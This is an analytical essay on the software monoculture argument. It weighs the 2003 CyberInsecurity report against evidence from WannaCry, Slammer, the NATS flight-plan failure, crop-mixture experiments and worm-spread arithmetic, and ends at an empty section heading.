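# The Software Monoculture Argument and Diversity as a Security Property

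## What a software monoculture is

A software monoculture is a group of computers with so many shared weaknesses that one attack can reach most of the group. The word comes from farming, where it means a single crop grown over a wide area. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists, is the best-known statement of the danger. It argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks at the same time. It recommended diversity, meaning the use of more than one kind of system, so that no single attack could take everything down. The same reasoning applies to newer proposals to build rules about computer use into chips.

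### How one flaw reaches many machines

An operating system, such as Windows, Linux or Apple's macOS, is the program that runs a computer's hardware and that its other programs depend on. Programs this large always contain mistakes. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets an outsider make the machine do something its makers never intended. An exploit is the code or message that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is the maker's correction. A worm is a program that carries an exploit and copies itself from machine to machine without any help from users.

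The WannaCry worm of May 2017 involved all of these. Windows computers share files over a network using a protocol (an agreed set of rules for exchanging messages) called SMB. Microsoft's code for an old version of SMB had a flaw that let anyone who sent it a specially built packet run programs on the receiving machine. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit, EternalBlue. The worm appeared on 12 May, according to CERT-EU's *WannaCry Ransomware Campaign Exploiting SMB Vulnerability* (2017). It encrypted the victim's files and demanded about $300 in Bitcoin for the key.

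According to an analysis Microsoft (2017) wrote during the attack, each infected machine attacked other machines on its local network while also trying the exploit on random internet addresses. The worm carried no information about who was at an address or what the machine there was for. If a machine running unpatched Windows answered, it was infected and began attacking others in the same way.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services, and locked 34 of them out of devices. NHS England estimated that about 19,500 appointments were lost.

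The locking stopped the same evening because of an oddity in the worm. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a certain web domain and shut itself down if it got a response. A security researcher noticed this and made the domain respond. This disarmed new infections across the world because every copy had the same weakness, which made the worm something of a monoculture too.

### Common vulnerability, not identical machines

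The computers that WannaCry reached varied. More than 90 percent of NHS devices ran Windows 7, but about 5 percent ran the much older Windows XP, including some medical devices, such as MRI scanners, with the operating system built in. CERT-EU lists nearly a dozen desktop and server versions of Windows as open to the attack if unpatched. Microsoft says the worm's exploit worked only on Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 and older systems, but that was enough for the attacker. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, told the National Audit Office that all the infected organisations shared the same vulnerability.

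In *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, his side of a public debate with Scott Charney of Microsoft, Geer (2004) argues that systems become a monoculture by "going above a critical threshold of common vulnerability". People may notice this threshold only after they have crossed it, because nobody has a list of undiscovered flaws. The usual dictionary sense of monoculture, a set of identical things, is the wrong one for security. Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, had argued that no monoculture existed because every Windows machine had its own mix of settings, patches, firewall rules and antivirus files. Geer answered that Ranum had confused monoculture with cloning.

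Geer gave no number for the threshold, and it is hard to see how he could have, since it depends on the attack and on which machines one counts. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) studied a worm that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database program in January 2003. They counted at least 75,000 infected machines, a tiny share of those on the internet, but within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 percent of the unpatched SQL Server machines it could infect.

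The figures in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) allow a rough calculation of how the number of machines sharing a flaw affects the speed of a worm. The internet's address system had room for about 4.3 billion addresses, so a random guess hit one of 75,000 vulnerable machines about once in 57,000 tries. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine made about 4,000 guesses a second, so it found a new victim about every 14 seconds. At that rate, the number of infected machines doubles about every 10 seconds. The paper reported a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, which is consistent with this estimate, since 75,000 was a lower bound and more vulnerable machines would make the worm spread faster.

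With half as many vulnerable machines, the number of infections would have taken twice as long to double, which would have slowed the worm but not stopped it. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm this fast could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour, and concluded that less popular software had become worth attacking. Running less popular software therefore gives weaker protection than it may seem to, at least against a fast worm.

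A shared protocol does not make a monoculture either. Nearly every device on the internet uses TCP, a protocol for exchanging streams of data, but many different programs implement it, and a programming mistake in one need not be present in the others. Geer insisted on this point, since otherwise any common standard would count as a danger. He acknowledged that a protocol can lead to a monoculture indirectly. After attacks on equipment that used SNMP, a protocol for managing networks, he blamed ASN.1, the notation that defines SNMP's messages. By his account, ASN.1 was so complicated that virtually the whole world relied on one program to translate it into working code.

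### Monopoly, centralization and single points of failure

People often use "monoculture" for three other conditions that may accompany it but need not.

A monopoly is a position in a market. A company could hold an entire market with two operating systems written by separate teams with no shared code, and a worm built for one would not infect the other. Something similar happened in 2017, when WannaCry's exploit failed on Windows 10, which came from the same seller as the versions it infected. Conversely, competing firms' products can contain the same piece of code, as in Geer's example of an ASN.1 translator.

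Centralization means that one operator is in charge. The English health service was centralized in some parts and decentralized in others. NHS Digital centrally ran two national services, the NHSmail email system and the Spine, which holds secure databases of patient information, and WannaCry infected neither. The trusts were each responsible for their own security, and NHS Digital could warn them but had no power to make them act. The worm spread among the trusts, whose independent management had done nothing to make their machines different from one another.

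A single point of failure is one component whose loss stops everything that depends on it, such as the computer that handles a city's emergency calls. It is the only one of its kind, so an attack cannot spread from it to others like it. Geer and colleagues argued that society can identify a unique and valuable machine and assign trained people to protect it, but cannot do so for millions of desktop computers, whose owners are not security experts and should not have to be. The danger with those computers is cascade failure, which spreads from machine to machine with no further effort by whoever started it.

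### Why monocultures form

A monoculture can arise without anyone planning it. Software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy, so the firm with the most customers can have the lowest cost per customer. Its customers get a cheaper product, and more people look for its faults. An organisation that uses one system also needs only one set of skills. Its technicians can stand in for one another and test each patch once, and it can hire from a large pool of people who already know the product.

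Network effects, by which a product becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it, also favour monoculture. Geer and colleagues gave the example of Microsoft Office. People whose colleagues all exchanged Office documents had little choice but to use Office, which in turn gave them a reason to stay with Windows. Backward compatibility matters too. Geer attributed 80 percent of the labour cost of deploying a new version of Windows to keeping old programs working. He cited no source for the figure, but the tendency to preserve compatibility is real, and it weakens security because old code brings its old flaws with it. This is the most likely reason one SMB flaw appeared in so many generations of Windows.

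Attackers add to the uniformity. Geer pointed out that a worm with several ways of breaking in may use a different hole in each machine, but it installs the same back door on all of them for later access. According to CERT-EU, WannaCry, for example, installed a back door called DoublePulsar on the systems it infected, and also used copies of DoublePulsar that earlier intruders had left behind.

Variety also causes problems. Some trusts told the National Audit Office that they struggled to run many different versions of Windows, often after mergers, and that Microsoft no longer supported some of them. These trusts bore the expense of a mixed estate but got little protection from it, because the versions shared the flaw that mattered. Geer agreed with his opponent that diversity is not cheap.

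### Redundancy is not diversity

The usual way to make a system reliable is redundancy, in the sense of keeping extra copies of the same thing. This works well against random faults. If a server and its spare each break down on one day in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will be down on about one day in a million. But their failures are not independent when both run the same flawed program on the same data. If the flaw stops one server, it will also stop the other, so the chance of losing both to that flaw is the same as the chance of losing one.

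Britain's air traffic control service, NATS, learned this on 28 August 2023. One of its systems takes in flight plans from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body, and picks out the part of each route that lies in British airspace. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what followed. The airline's original plan included the point DVL, the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Eurocontrol's software routinely adds points along a route, and one it added here was Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL. When the NATS program looked for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace, it matched the French DVL to the American one, which produced a route that left Britain before entering it. The program could not process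 this route and shut itself down, as designed, to keep false data from the controllers.

The backup then took over. It had separate hardware, power and data feeds, but it "applied the same logic to the flight plan with the same result" (NATS, 2023). Both systems were down within 20 seconds. They had handled more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without failing together. Staff had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so in a busy period, and the Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 people.

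Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate systems fail from one shared cause. A flight plan triggered this one by accident, but an attacker would look for such an input on purpose. More spares would not have helped. Geer and colleagues likewise recommended redundancy against random faults and diversity against cascades.

Diversity can take two forms. Design diversity means separately developed implementations that do the same job, such as a backup program written by another team to the same specification. A second team might also have mishandled two places with the same name some 4,000 nautical miles apart, since two groups of good programmers could both overlook such a case. Artificial diversity is automatic variation among copies of one product, so that an exploit that works on one copy fails on the next.

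### A root shared by every device

This question is now most pressing for the root of trust, a part of a computer much smaller than an operating system. A root of trust is the component or key that everyone assumes is correct, because every later security check depends on it. Attestation is a device's signed statement about what hardware and software it is running, which a remote party can check. Hardware-enabled governance uses mechanisms in or beside a chip to verify or enforce rules on the use of computing power. The chips are usually AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. Universal compute governance would extend such rules to all computing devices, including phones and laptops.

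If all those devices relied on the same root, they would be a monoculture by Geer's definition, even if they differed in maker, operating system and purpose. A flaw in the root, or the theft of its signing key, could expose every one of them. Windows users may have crossed the threshold without noticing, but a shared root would cross it by design. Repair could also be harder. Most of WannaCry's victims could have installed a patch released two months earlier, whereas a flaw in a chip's circuitry, or in start-up code permanently set at the factory, may have no patch.

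A universal root of trust can reasonably be defended, because it is tiny next to Windows and its makers can examine it far more closely. Geer observed that all known life shares the same basic metabolism, and that the genes behind it are the best protected of all, so he did not regard every shared core as a mistake. But a universal root would belong to both of the classes that the 2003 report kept apart. The signing key is a unique asset that its owner can guard, while the hardware that relies on it would be in billions of devices, many of them held by people with the time and motive to take one apart.

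## The 2003 report, premise by premise

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, published *CyberInsecurity* on 24 September 2003. Its seven authors were Daniel Geer, Rebecca Bace, Peter Gutmann, Perry Metzger, Charles Pfleeger, John Quarterman and Bruce Schneier. Gutmann worked at a university and the other six in industry.

The report contains two arguments that are easy to run together. One is about sameness, and would apply to any system that nearly everyone used. The other is about Microsoft's code, which the authors thought unusually bad. The argument from sameness has five steps:

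1. Nearly all the computers in the hands of end users have the same vulnerabilities.
2. Attacks on these computers cascade, because a worm has to guess very little about its next target.
3. Redundancy cannot stop a cascade, but using several kinds of system can limit it.
4. Lock-in, meaning whatever makes it costly for customers to leave Microsoft, keeps the monoculture in place.
5. The market will not correct this, so governments must.

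### Shared flaws and cascades

The report cited market share as evidence that machines shared flaws. IDC, a market research firm, put Windows at 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and another firm, OneStat.com, estimated its share at over 97 percent. Both figures count copies of Windows, but the argument depends on how many machines were open to the same attack, which could be much lower. For example, the Melissa virus of 1999, which mailed itself to 50 people from each victim's address book, posed a real threat only to computers that ran Windows, Word 97 and the Outlook mail program together, according to Salon (1999). The 94 percent is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of vulnerable machines than an estimate of it. It also leaves out servers, the machines that supply web pages, mail and data to other computers. Microsoft did not have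 a majority of the server market. Ward (2003) reported in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* that the authors declined to discuss servers at their press conference.

The report's two examples of cascades were Nimda, a worm of 2001, and Slammer. Nimda could spread through any of five vulnerabilities, so a machine patched against one could still be infected through another. This supports the claim that attacks cascade but weakens the claim that diversity limits them, because an attacker can also pack exploits for different systems into one worm. Diversity makes this extra work necessary, but some attackers will do it. The Morris worm, which disrupted much of the internet in November 1988, carried versions of itself for two makes of computer, VAX and Sun.

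Slammer is good evidence that a worm can spread without any information about its targets, but not that nearly all end users' machines were alike, since it attacked a database program that few computers ran. Geer and colleagues wrote that Slammer and Nimda had attacked millions of Windows computers. Moore and colleagues' count for Slammer was far lower, so if Geer and colleagues meant infections, Nimda probably accounts for most of them.

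The report also estimates how fast the danger was growing. It assumes that the number of networked computers rises by 50 percent a year and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a factor of 1.59 a year. Multiplying 1.5 by 1.59 gives about 2.4, so total computing power would double roughly every ten months. If attackers can hijack a constant fraction of it, their power doubles at the same rate. The report gives the doubling time as ten months but the yearly factor as 2.7, which would mean doubling in a little over eight months.

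A second calculation, of the value of communication, contains a larger error. Reed's law is a rule of thumb that a network's value grows as 2 to the power N, where N is the number of users, because that is roughly how many groups they can form. If N rises by half, the value rises by a factor of 2 to the power N/2. The report gives the factor as 2 to the power 1.5, or 2.8, which is correct only when N is 3. The five steps do not depend on either calculation.

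The report defends diversification mainly on principle, comparing it to growing several crops and to spreading risk in finance. It gives no example of a mixed population of computers that withstood a worm. It could have used Melissa, which, as Salon pointed out, stopped when it reached a Mac, a network using Lotus Notes or a user with an older version of Word. The report also acknowledges that other systems suffer when Microsoft's are infected, as can happen when a worm's traffic fills a shared network. One author told reporters that diversity was necessary but by no means sufficient, a weaker claim than the report's statement that diversification "assures that attacks will be limited".

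### Lock-in and the market

Geer and colleagues blamed lock-in on what they called tight integration. By their account, Microsoft connected its applications to Windows through interfaces so complex and poorly documented that competitors could not use them, and Microsoft could change them whenever it liked. Their test case was the web browser Internet Explorer, which Microsoft had built deep into Windows. Apple's Safari also shared its page-drawing code with other programs, but Apple kept that code in an ordinary library that was easy to replace. The comparison is good evidence that Microsoft chose tight integration, but weaker evidence that integration kept customers on Windows.

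Carroll (2003), a software engineer, explained the same dominance differently in *CCIA Microsoft report*. A young software market is fragmented, he argued, so each program can reach only a few customers. Once one platform gets slightly ahead, more developers write for it, costs fall and more customers come. Linux was absorbing the rest of the Unix market in this way, and nobody was proposing that governments stop it. If Carroll was right, the monoculture would largely survive the end of lock-in. The two explanations are compatible, and the report itself mentions network effects, but the balance between them matters because forcing Microsoft to open its interfaces would produce diversity only if closed interfaces were what had prevented it.

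The case for government action is the weakest part of the argument. The authors said that poor security spreads harm across all users, and that whoever locks customers in should bear responsibility for the failures. This is a recognisable market failure, since a seller who does not pay for the damage has too little reason to prevent it. But *What's the Cybersecurity Czar's Job?*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, points out that a market failure does not automatically call for government action. One option it considers is for government, as a buyer, to pay extra for software that resists attack.

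The authors disagreed about this at the launch. Several told reporters that government would have to lead, while Schneier said businesses would fix the problem once they recognised it.

### Was Microsoft's code worse?

None of the five steps requires Microsoft's code to be bad. Metzger told Ward and other reporters on a call that the problem would be the same if every machine ran Mac OS X, and Schneier said he would put none of the blame on Microsoft. But Geer, on the same call, blamed the platform's dominance "coupled with its insecurity", which is also the report's position. He named both dangers again in a later article, as "identicality and flaw density".

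The number of flaws in a program affects how often attackers find a way in, but how many machines they can then reach depends on how many run the same software. If Microsoft had halved the number of flaws in Windows, attacks might have become rarer, but each could still have reached just as many computers.

The report estimated how flawed Microsoft's code was from the amount of it. Geer and colleagues put Microsoft's operating systems at four to six times the code volume of competitors' systems, and assumed that complexity grows as the square of code volume. The squares of 4 and 6 are 16 and 36, which they gave as 15 to 35. They reasoned that complexity produces flaws, so one should assume by default that Microsoft's products had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as other operating systems.

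Even the first number is doubtful. Wheeler, in *Counting Source Lines of Code (SLOC)*, found over 30 million lines in Red Hat Linux 7.1, a version of Linux sold with a browser and many other programs. Windows would have had to contain 120 to 180 million lines to be four to six times as large. The ratio would be higher for a stripped-down Linux, so it depends on what one counts as the operating system.

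The authors also called the growth rate of Microsoft's code indisputably exceptional. They put Windows NT's growth at 35 percent a year, close to the 34 percent that The Register (1998) reported from Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's head of research. By comparison, Red Hat Linux 7.1 was more than 60 percent larger than a version released about a year earlier.

The square law makes sense if any part of a program can interfere with any other. A program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so doubling the parts creates about four times as many pairs. But programmers divide large programs into modules precisely to prevent such interference. Suppose a program of size N consists of N/s modules of size s, each with complexity s², and the modules barely affect one another. The total complexity is then N/s × s², or N × s. If the modules stay the same size, four to six times as much code means only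 four to six times the complexity. If the modules also double in size, complexity grows 8 to 12 times. It grows 16 to 36 times only if the modules grow by the same factor as the program.

The report acknowledged part of this difficulty. It said that code bloat matters most within modules, and argued that Microsoft's tight integration merged its modules into larger ones. Carroll replied that Windows consisted of components with separate code, and doubted that the browser team ever had to read the graphics code. He inferred this from Microsoft's general design practice, so it remained unclear how large the modules really were.

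The report also makes an error in applying the law. For Windows NT, code growth of 35 percent gives 1.35² = 1.82, which matches the report's figure of an 80 percent rise in complexity. For Internet Explorer, the report gives a 380 percent rise in complexity for code growth of 220 percent. Code that grows by 220 percent becomes 3.2 times as large, and 3.2² is about 10, a rise of more than 900 percent. The 380 percent figure appears to come from squaring 2.2 instead.

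The last step, from complexity to flaws, is also an assumption. The report treated security flaws as a fraction of all faults, but that fraction can vary with how carefully a company tests its code and how much of the code outsiders can reach. The report did not check its prediction against actual flaw counts. O'Grady (2003), in *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?*, cited a study by the London firm mi2g that found more breaches of Linux than of Microsoft's server product. Breaches are a poor measure of flaws, since they also depend on how many servers are exposed and how well people run them, but one would not expect this result if Microsoft's code had 15 times as many flaws. A larger and more tightly connected system probably does have more flaws, but there is little evidence for the 15-fold figure.

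The report is more convincing about patches. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by 16 September 2003, about one every six or seven days. Many home users did not understand them, and operators of critical systems delayed them for fear of breaking something else. When the Slammer worm struck, the patch for the flaw it exploited was six months old. Known flaws therefore accumulated on unpatched machines. But this would happen to any popular system with frequent patches, and Carroll argued that a standard system was easier to patch than a varied one.

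### The remedies and the 50 percent cap

The report offers several concrete solutions, although Schneier told reporters that the authors were speaking as scientists, not policy people, and Ward wrote that they offered none. It rejects splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, which would replace one monopoly with two. It instead calls on governments to make Microsoft publish the specifications of the main interfaces in Windows and Office, help others develop replacement components, and agree on future interfaces with the rest of the industry.

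Geer and colleagues also wanted Office on other platforms. One version of this remedy would bar Microsoft from releasing Office for Windows until it had released equally good versions for Linux and Mac OS X. Another would require it to document its interfaces, including the protocols of its Exchange mail server, so that competitors could write alternatives. They thought splitting Office into its components would be better still. If governments chose to regulate Microsoft's conduct, they argued, users harmed by security flaws should also be able to sue.

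The authors' boldest remedy was to cap each operating system at 50 percent of the installed base in a government or a critical industry, a rule they said "would moot monoculture risk".

The premises support some limit on sameness, but they do not justify setting it at 50 percent. The cap also applies to operating systems, whereas the danger comes from common vulnerabilities. Two systems with half the market each can contain the same faulty component. O'Grady gave the example of OpenSSH, a remote login program that came with most versions of Linux and had a flaw that became public in the same month as the report. Putting Office on every platform could make this worse. Melissa travelled in Word documents, and if Word worked the same way everywhere, a similar virus might cross between the systems that the cap was meant to separate.

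Staying under 50 percent also doesn't prevent a cascade, as Slammer showed. If the cap applies only across an industry, half the companies could run only Windows and the other half only Linux, and a single worm could still disable every computer in a company. This may be tolerable if customers can go elsewhere, as they perhaps could with banks, but the patients of a city's only hospital could not.

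A 50 percent cap on each operating system's share guarantees that at least half the machines will escape an attack that works on only one system. This fits the report's separate passage on insurance, which measures risk by what remains operational after the monoculture fails. By that measure, though, the right cap depends on how many machines an organisation needs. One that cannot function without two-thirds of its computers would need at least three operating systems, none running on more than a third of the machines. Fifty percent is just the highest cap that prevents any one system from having a majority.

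The costs of such a rule were just as uncertain. Carroll cited an estimate by the economist Stan Liebowitz that breaking up Microsoft would cost up to $300 billion over three years, and expected compulsory diversity to cost much more. The report quotes mi2g's estimate that malicious software had caused up to $107 billion of damage worldwide that year. These figures don't show whether the rule would be worth its cost, because Liebowitz was estimating the cost of a break-up, which the authors opposed, and mi2g was counting all malicious software, including attacks that diversity would not have prevented.

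Geer later described the choice without figures in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*. He said an organisation could accept a monoculture and manage its risks consistently, or avoid one to survive.

### The warning about trusted computing

When the report came out, an industry group called TCPA and a Microsoft project called Palladium were working on "trusted computing", which relied on attestation. Geer and colleagues feared this would deepen lock-in. They imagined a "Trusted Outlook" that would exchange messages only with a "Trusted Exchange Server".

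Until then, a competitor could hope to study the messages between Outlook and Exchange and write a program that imitated either one. Attestation would defeat this, because even a perfect imitation would lack the key needed to prove it was the approved program. Microsoft could present the restriction as protection against viruses and junk mail, and customers would find it harder than ever to leave. The authors said governments had no more critical duty than to keep trusted computing from creating more lock-in.

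This was a prediction about market power. The report did not discuss whether the trusted hardware itself might have a flaw that every computer shared. Its warning still applies to hardware rules for all computers, since whoever decides which software a device may certify can also decide whose products may connect.

### The publisher, the dismissal and the earlier versions

CCIA had a clear interest in the report's conclusions. Its members included AOL, Oracle and Sun, all competitors of Microsoft. It had filed briefs in the American antitrust trial and was taking part in the European investigation. It also wrote the report's introduction, which accused Microsoft of illegally shutting out competitors. The authors said that CCIA had not paid them or funded the writing (Fisher, 2003, *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*). Verton (2003), a *Computerworld* reporter, thought that the association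 had undermined their claim to independence anyway.

CCIA's commercial interest is a better reason to be wary of the report's remedies than of its premises. Open interfaces and a cap on Windows would have created business for CCIA's members, but that does not affect whether the technical premises, such as how fast a worm spreads, are true.

Geer lost his job around the time the report was published, possibly because of it. He was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy whose clients included Microsoft. On Thursday 25 September, the day after publication, @stake announced that he had left and that his last day had been Tuesday, although he had introduced himself to reporters on Wednesday as its employee. The company also said that it had not known about the report until it was published. If both of the company's statements were true, the report could not have been the reason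 he left.

Yet @stake's explanations were all about the report. Kobly (2003), in *@Stake pulls pin on Geer*, relayed a company statement that the report's "values and opinions" were not in line with @stake's. EDRi, a European digital rights group, reported that the company said Geer had not obtained approval to release it. An unnamed official told Verton that the content was not the issue and that Geer had failed to show respect for a client.

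@stake and Microsoft both denied that Microsoft was involved in Geer's dismissal. Geer told Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, that the truth would be "forever impossible to ascertain", and that a powerful company might not have needed to make a phone call. He also said that nine academics had declined to sign the report because it was "too hot for their position". Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers Geer had approached, said he had other reasons for declining.

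Chris Wysopal, @stake's research director, agreed that diversity was a widely accepted part of good defence, though he disliked how the report presented the idea. Schneier said that security researchers had made the same point after the Morris worm.

Strassmann (1998), in *Microsoft*, had already called the company's dominance a threat to national security, making the same comparison to crops and complaint about complexity as the 2003 report. He expected a deliberate attack by terrorists or in wartime, and wanted buyers to demand warranties backed by insurance. His main figure was Microsoft's share of the profits of all publicly traded software firms, which rose from 23.7 percent in 1987 to 55.6 percent in 1997. That share measures commercial power but gives little indication of how many machines share a flaw. He asserted that the risks of uniformity now outweighed its benefits, but he estimated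 neither.

Salon was more careful in 1999 and conceded that an all-Mac office would be nearly as vulnerable if people wrote as many viruses for Macs. In early 2002 two biologists made the argument in a letter to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes the letter, which said that uniformity had made both communication and contagion easier, and that computer infections, like biological ones, depend on how susceptible the population is.

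## The comparison with crops and epidemics

In his 2004 debate with Charney, Geer used biology as evidence about computers as well as a way of explaining them. His null hypothesis was that the lessons of nature apply to computing, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who doubted it. His examples were Ireland's reliance on potatoes, the boll weevil's attack on cotton in the American South, and cocoa farming in Brazil. Other writers add bananas. Genetic sameness mattered much more in some of these cases than in others, and bananas fit the argument best.

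### Potatoes, cotton and bananas

*Phytophthora infestans*, a fungus-like organism, causes late blight in potatoes. It reached Europe in 1845 and spread from Belgium across the mainland, then to Britain and Ireland. *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage* (Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues, 2013) compared the DNA of 11 preserved historical strains with that of 15 modern ones and concluded that a single lineage had caused the whole epidemic. *Historic Late Blight Outbreaks Caused by a Widespread Dominant Lineage* (Saville, Martin and Ristaino, 2016) found that one genotype caused both the European outbreaks and those that began in the United States in 1843. *Global historic pandemics caused by the FAM-1 genotype of Phytophthora infestans* (Saville and Ristaino, 2021) detected the same genotype on six continents.

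The blight itself was close to a monoculture, but the usual claim is about the potatoes. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2018), in *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*, say that the famine was worse because too many Irish potatoes belonged to one variety, the Lumper. *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes* gives a slightly different explanation: the potato varieties of the time, including the Lumper, were extremely susceptible. If all the available varieties were susceptible, a farmer who planted five of them could have lost all five. The blight's spread through North America and mainland Europe is consistent with this, since it is unlikely that farmers everywhere grew the Lumper. Breeding for resistance took off only at the start of the twentieth century, when breeders crossed in genes from the potato's wild relatives. The potatoes did have a common vulnerability,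 in Geer's sense, but mixing the existing varieties might not have removed it.

The famine also needs a separate explanation from the blight. *The early days of late blight* (Birch and Cooke, 2013) puts the deaths at almost a million. Many Irish people had little to eat besides potatoes, so they needed another food, whatever the genes of their potatoes. The equivalent for a hospital would be a way to treat patients while its computers are down.

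The boll weevil is an even weaker example. This beetle feeds on the buds and seed pods of cotton generally, so planting several varieties may have helped very little. A farmer who wanted protection needed a different crop. The NHS trusts that ran several versions of Windows were in a similar position when WannaCry struck.

Bananas fit the comparison much better. Growers propagate commercial bananas from pieces of existing plants, so the plants of one variety are clones. After a fungus ruined plantations of the leading variety, Gros Michel, the trade switched around 1950 to Cavendish, which resisted the fungus. Cavendish plants are clones too, and Hernandez-Castro and Rossman note that a related strain, Tropical Race 4, now threatens them. Genetic uniformity did expose every plant to the same disease, but the trade recovered by moving to a second monoculture, which has lasted more than seventy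 years. The case therefore also supports replacing a vulnerable product with a resistant one, as a software company does when it issues a patch.

Hernandez-Castro and Rossman tried to make the comparison exact with a measure from ecology, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each system's share of the market. It gives the number of equally common systems that would be just as diverse. For desktop operating systems in June 2013, when Windows had 91.5 percent of the market, it was 1.39. They said this was lower than in any living ecosystem, even a farmed one, but a Cavendish plantation would score exactly 1 if its banana varieties were counted the same way. The score also depends on what counts as a species. It rose to 3.97 when they treated each version of Windows and Mac OS as a separate system, though they accepted that the versions shared millions of lines of code.

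### The Yunnan rice experiment

None of these cases was an experiment. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2000) reports a good experiment with rice in the Chinese province of Yunnan. Rice blast, a fungal disease, badly damages the glutinous (sticky) rice that farmers grow there but does much less harm to their hybrid rice.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Current status and prospect of mixture planting for control of rice blast in Yunnan*, describe a failed first attempt to control blast by mixing varieties. In 1997 they planted different varieties in neighbouring small fields, but blast was still severe wherever the variety was susceptible. At a second site, the farmers instead planted one row of glutinous rice after every four rows of hybrid, much as some of them had been doing since about 1983, and the disease fell sharply.

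In 1998 the team extended the farmers' pattern to all the rice fields in five townships, 812 hectares. At each of 15 sites they divided one field into three plots, one with the mixture and one with each variety alone, and measured the share of flower-head branches that blast had killed. Glutinous rice had 94 to 99 percent less damage in the mixture than when grown alone, and the hybrid had 1 to 25 percent less. The next year they covered 3,342 hectares in ten townships. The results for glutinous rice were similar, but the hybrid benefited more than before, with damage averaging 59 percent lower in the mixture.

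This is strong evidence, because the plots at each site had the same soil, weather and farmer. It probably understates the benefit, since the mixed fields around the single-variety plots spread fewer spores to them than fields of glutinous rice would have. Oregon State University's *Researchers Cite New Planting System to Fight Rice Disease* (2000) claimed that mixtures work better on a larger scale, but the evidence for this is weaker because the weather and fungicide use also differed between the two years.

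Mixtures usually work mainly by dilution. A spore from a glutinous plant is likely to land on a hybrid plant that it cannot infect. But some of the effect in Yunnan may have had another cause, which has no equivalent in computers. The glutinous plants stood 35 to 40 centimetres taller than the hybrid, according to *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2005), so having shorter neighbours may have kept their heads drier.

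Mixtures have done less well in other trials. *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting*, a later test of one of the Yunnan pairs, found blast on 8.9 percent of the glutinous rice in the mixture and 22.1 percent when it was grown alone, a reduction of about 60 percent. *Prospects of a marker-aided varietal diversification strategy for disease control* (Borromeo, Wang and colleagues, 2001) reports that mixtures of resistant and susceptible japonica, another type of rice, had not significantly reduced disease. *Use of Multiline Cultivars and Cultivar Mixtures for Disease Management* (Mundt, 2002), a review by one of the Yunnan researchers, cites reductions of 4 to 89 percent for powdery mildew on cereals and warns that failed trials may go unpublished. Mundt attributes much of the variation to whether the diversity is functional, meaning that the varieties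 differ in their resistance to the particular disease. The same condition applies to software, since otherwise different systems can share a vulnerable component such as OpenSSH.

### The growth of a worm

For a worm that guesses addresses at random, one can work out the effect of diversity without any biology. Suppose that N machines share a flaw and each infected machine sends s probes a second to addresses chosen from the internet's 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Each probe has a chance of N/2³² of reaching a vulnerable machine. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine therefore finds new victims at a rate of

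r = s × N / 2³² per second,

and the number of infections doubles every 0.693/r seconds.

With 4,000 probes a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, Slammer's growth rate is r = 0.070 per second, so the number of infected machines doubles about every ten seconds. Moore and colleagues observed a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, which would require about 88,000 vulnerable machines at the same probe rate.

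Growth slows as more probes reach machines that are already infected. If I is the number infected, the rate falls to r × (1 − I/N), which produces an S-shaped curve. This curve fitted Slammer well until the worm's own traffic congested the network. Its total output peaked at about 55 million probes a second, or only about 700 from each of 75,000 machines. Without that congestion, the formula predicts that Slammer would have spread from one machine to 90 percent of the vulnerable population in a little over three minutes, whereas the actual outbreak took up to ten.

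Halving N halves r, so it only doubles the doubling time. The size of the benefit depends on when it is measured. After 85 seconds, a worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds has grown about a thousandfold, while one that doubles every 17 seconds has grown 32-fold. That is a 97 percent reduction, as large as any in Yunnan. A few minutes later, both worms will have infected nearly every machine they can. The machines that switched to another system are safe from this exploit, but infection is only briefly delayed for those that kept the flaw.

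Crop mixtures have the same weakness. In a model that Mundt describes, a field with equal numbers of susceptible and immune plants has half the expected disease on its susceptible plants after one generation of spread, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. The gap closes once the disease starts to run out of healthy tissue. In one trial with stem rust, a fast-spreading wheat disease, the reduction predicted from simple exponential growth was 75 percent, but the actual reduction was about 26 percent. Delay helps rice farmers because they harvest before the disease catches up. A worm outbreak has no such end date, so slowing it helps only if someone uses the time to stop it.

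### When diversity could stop an outbreak

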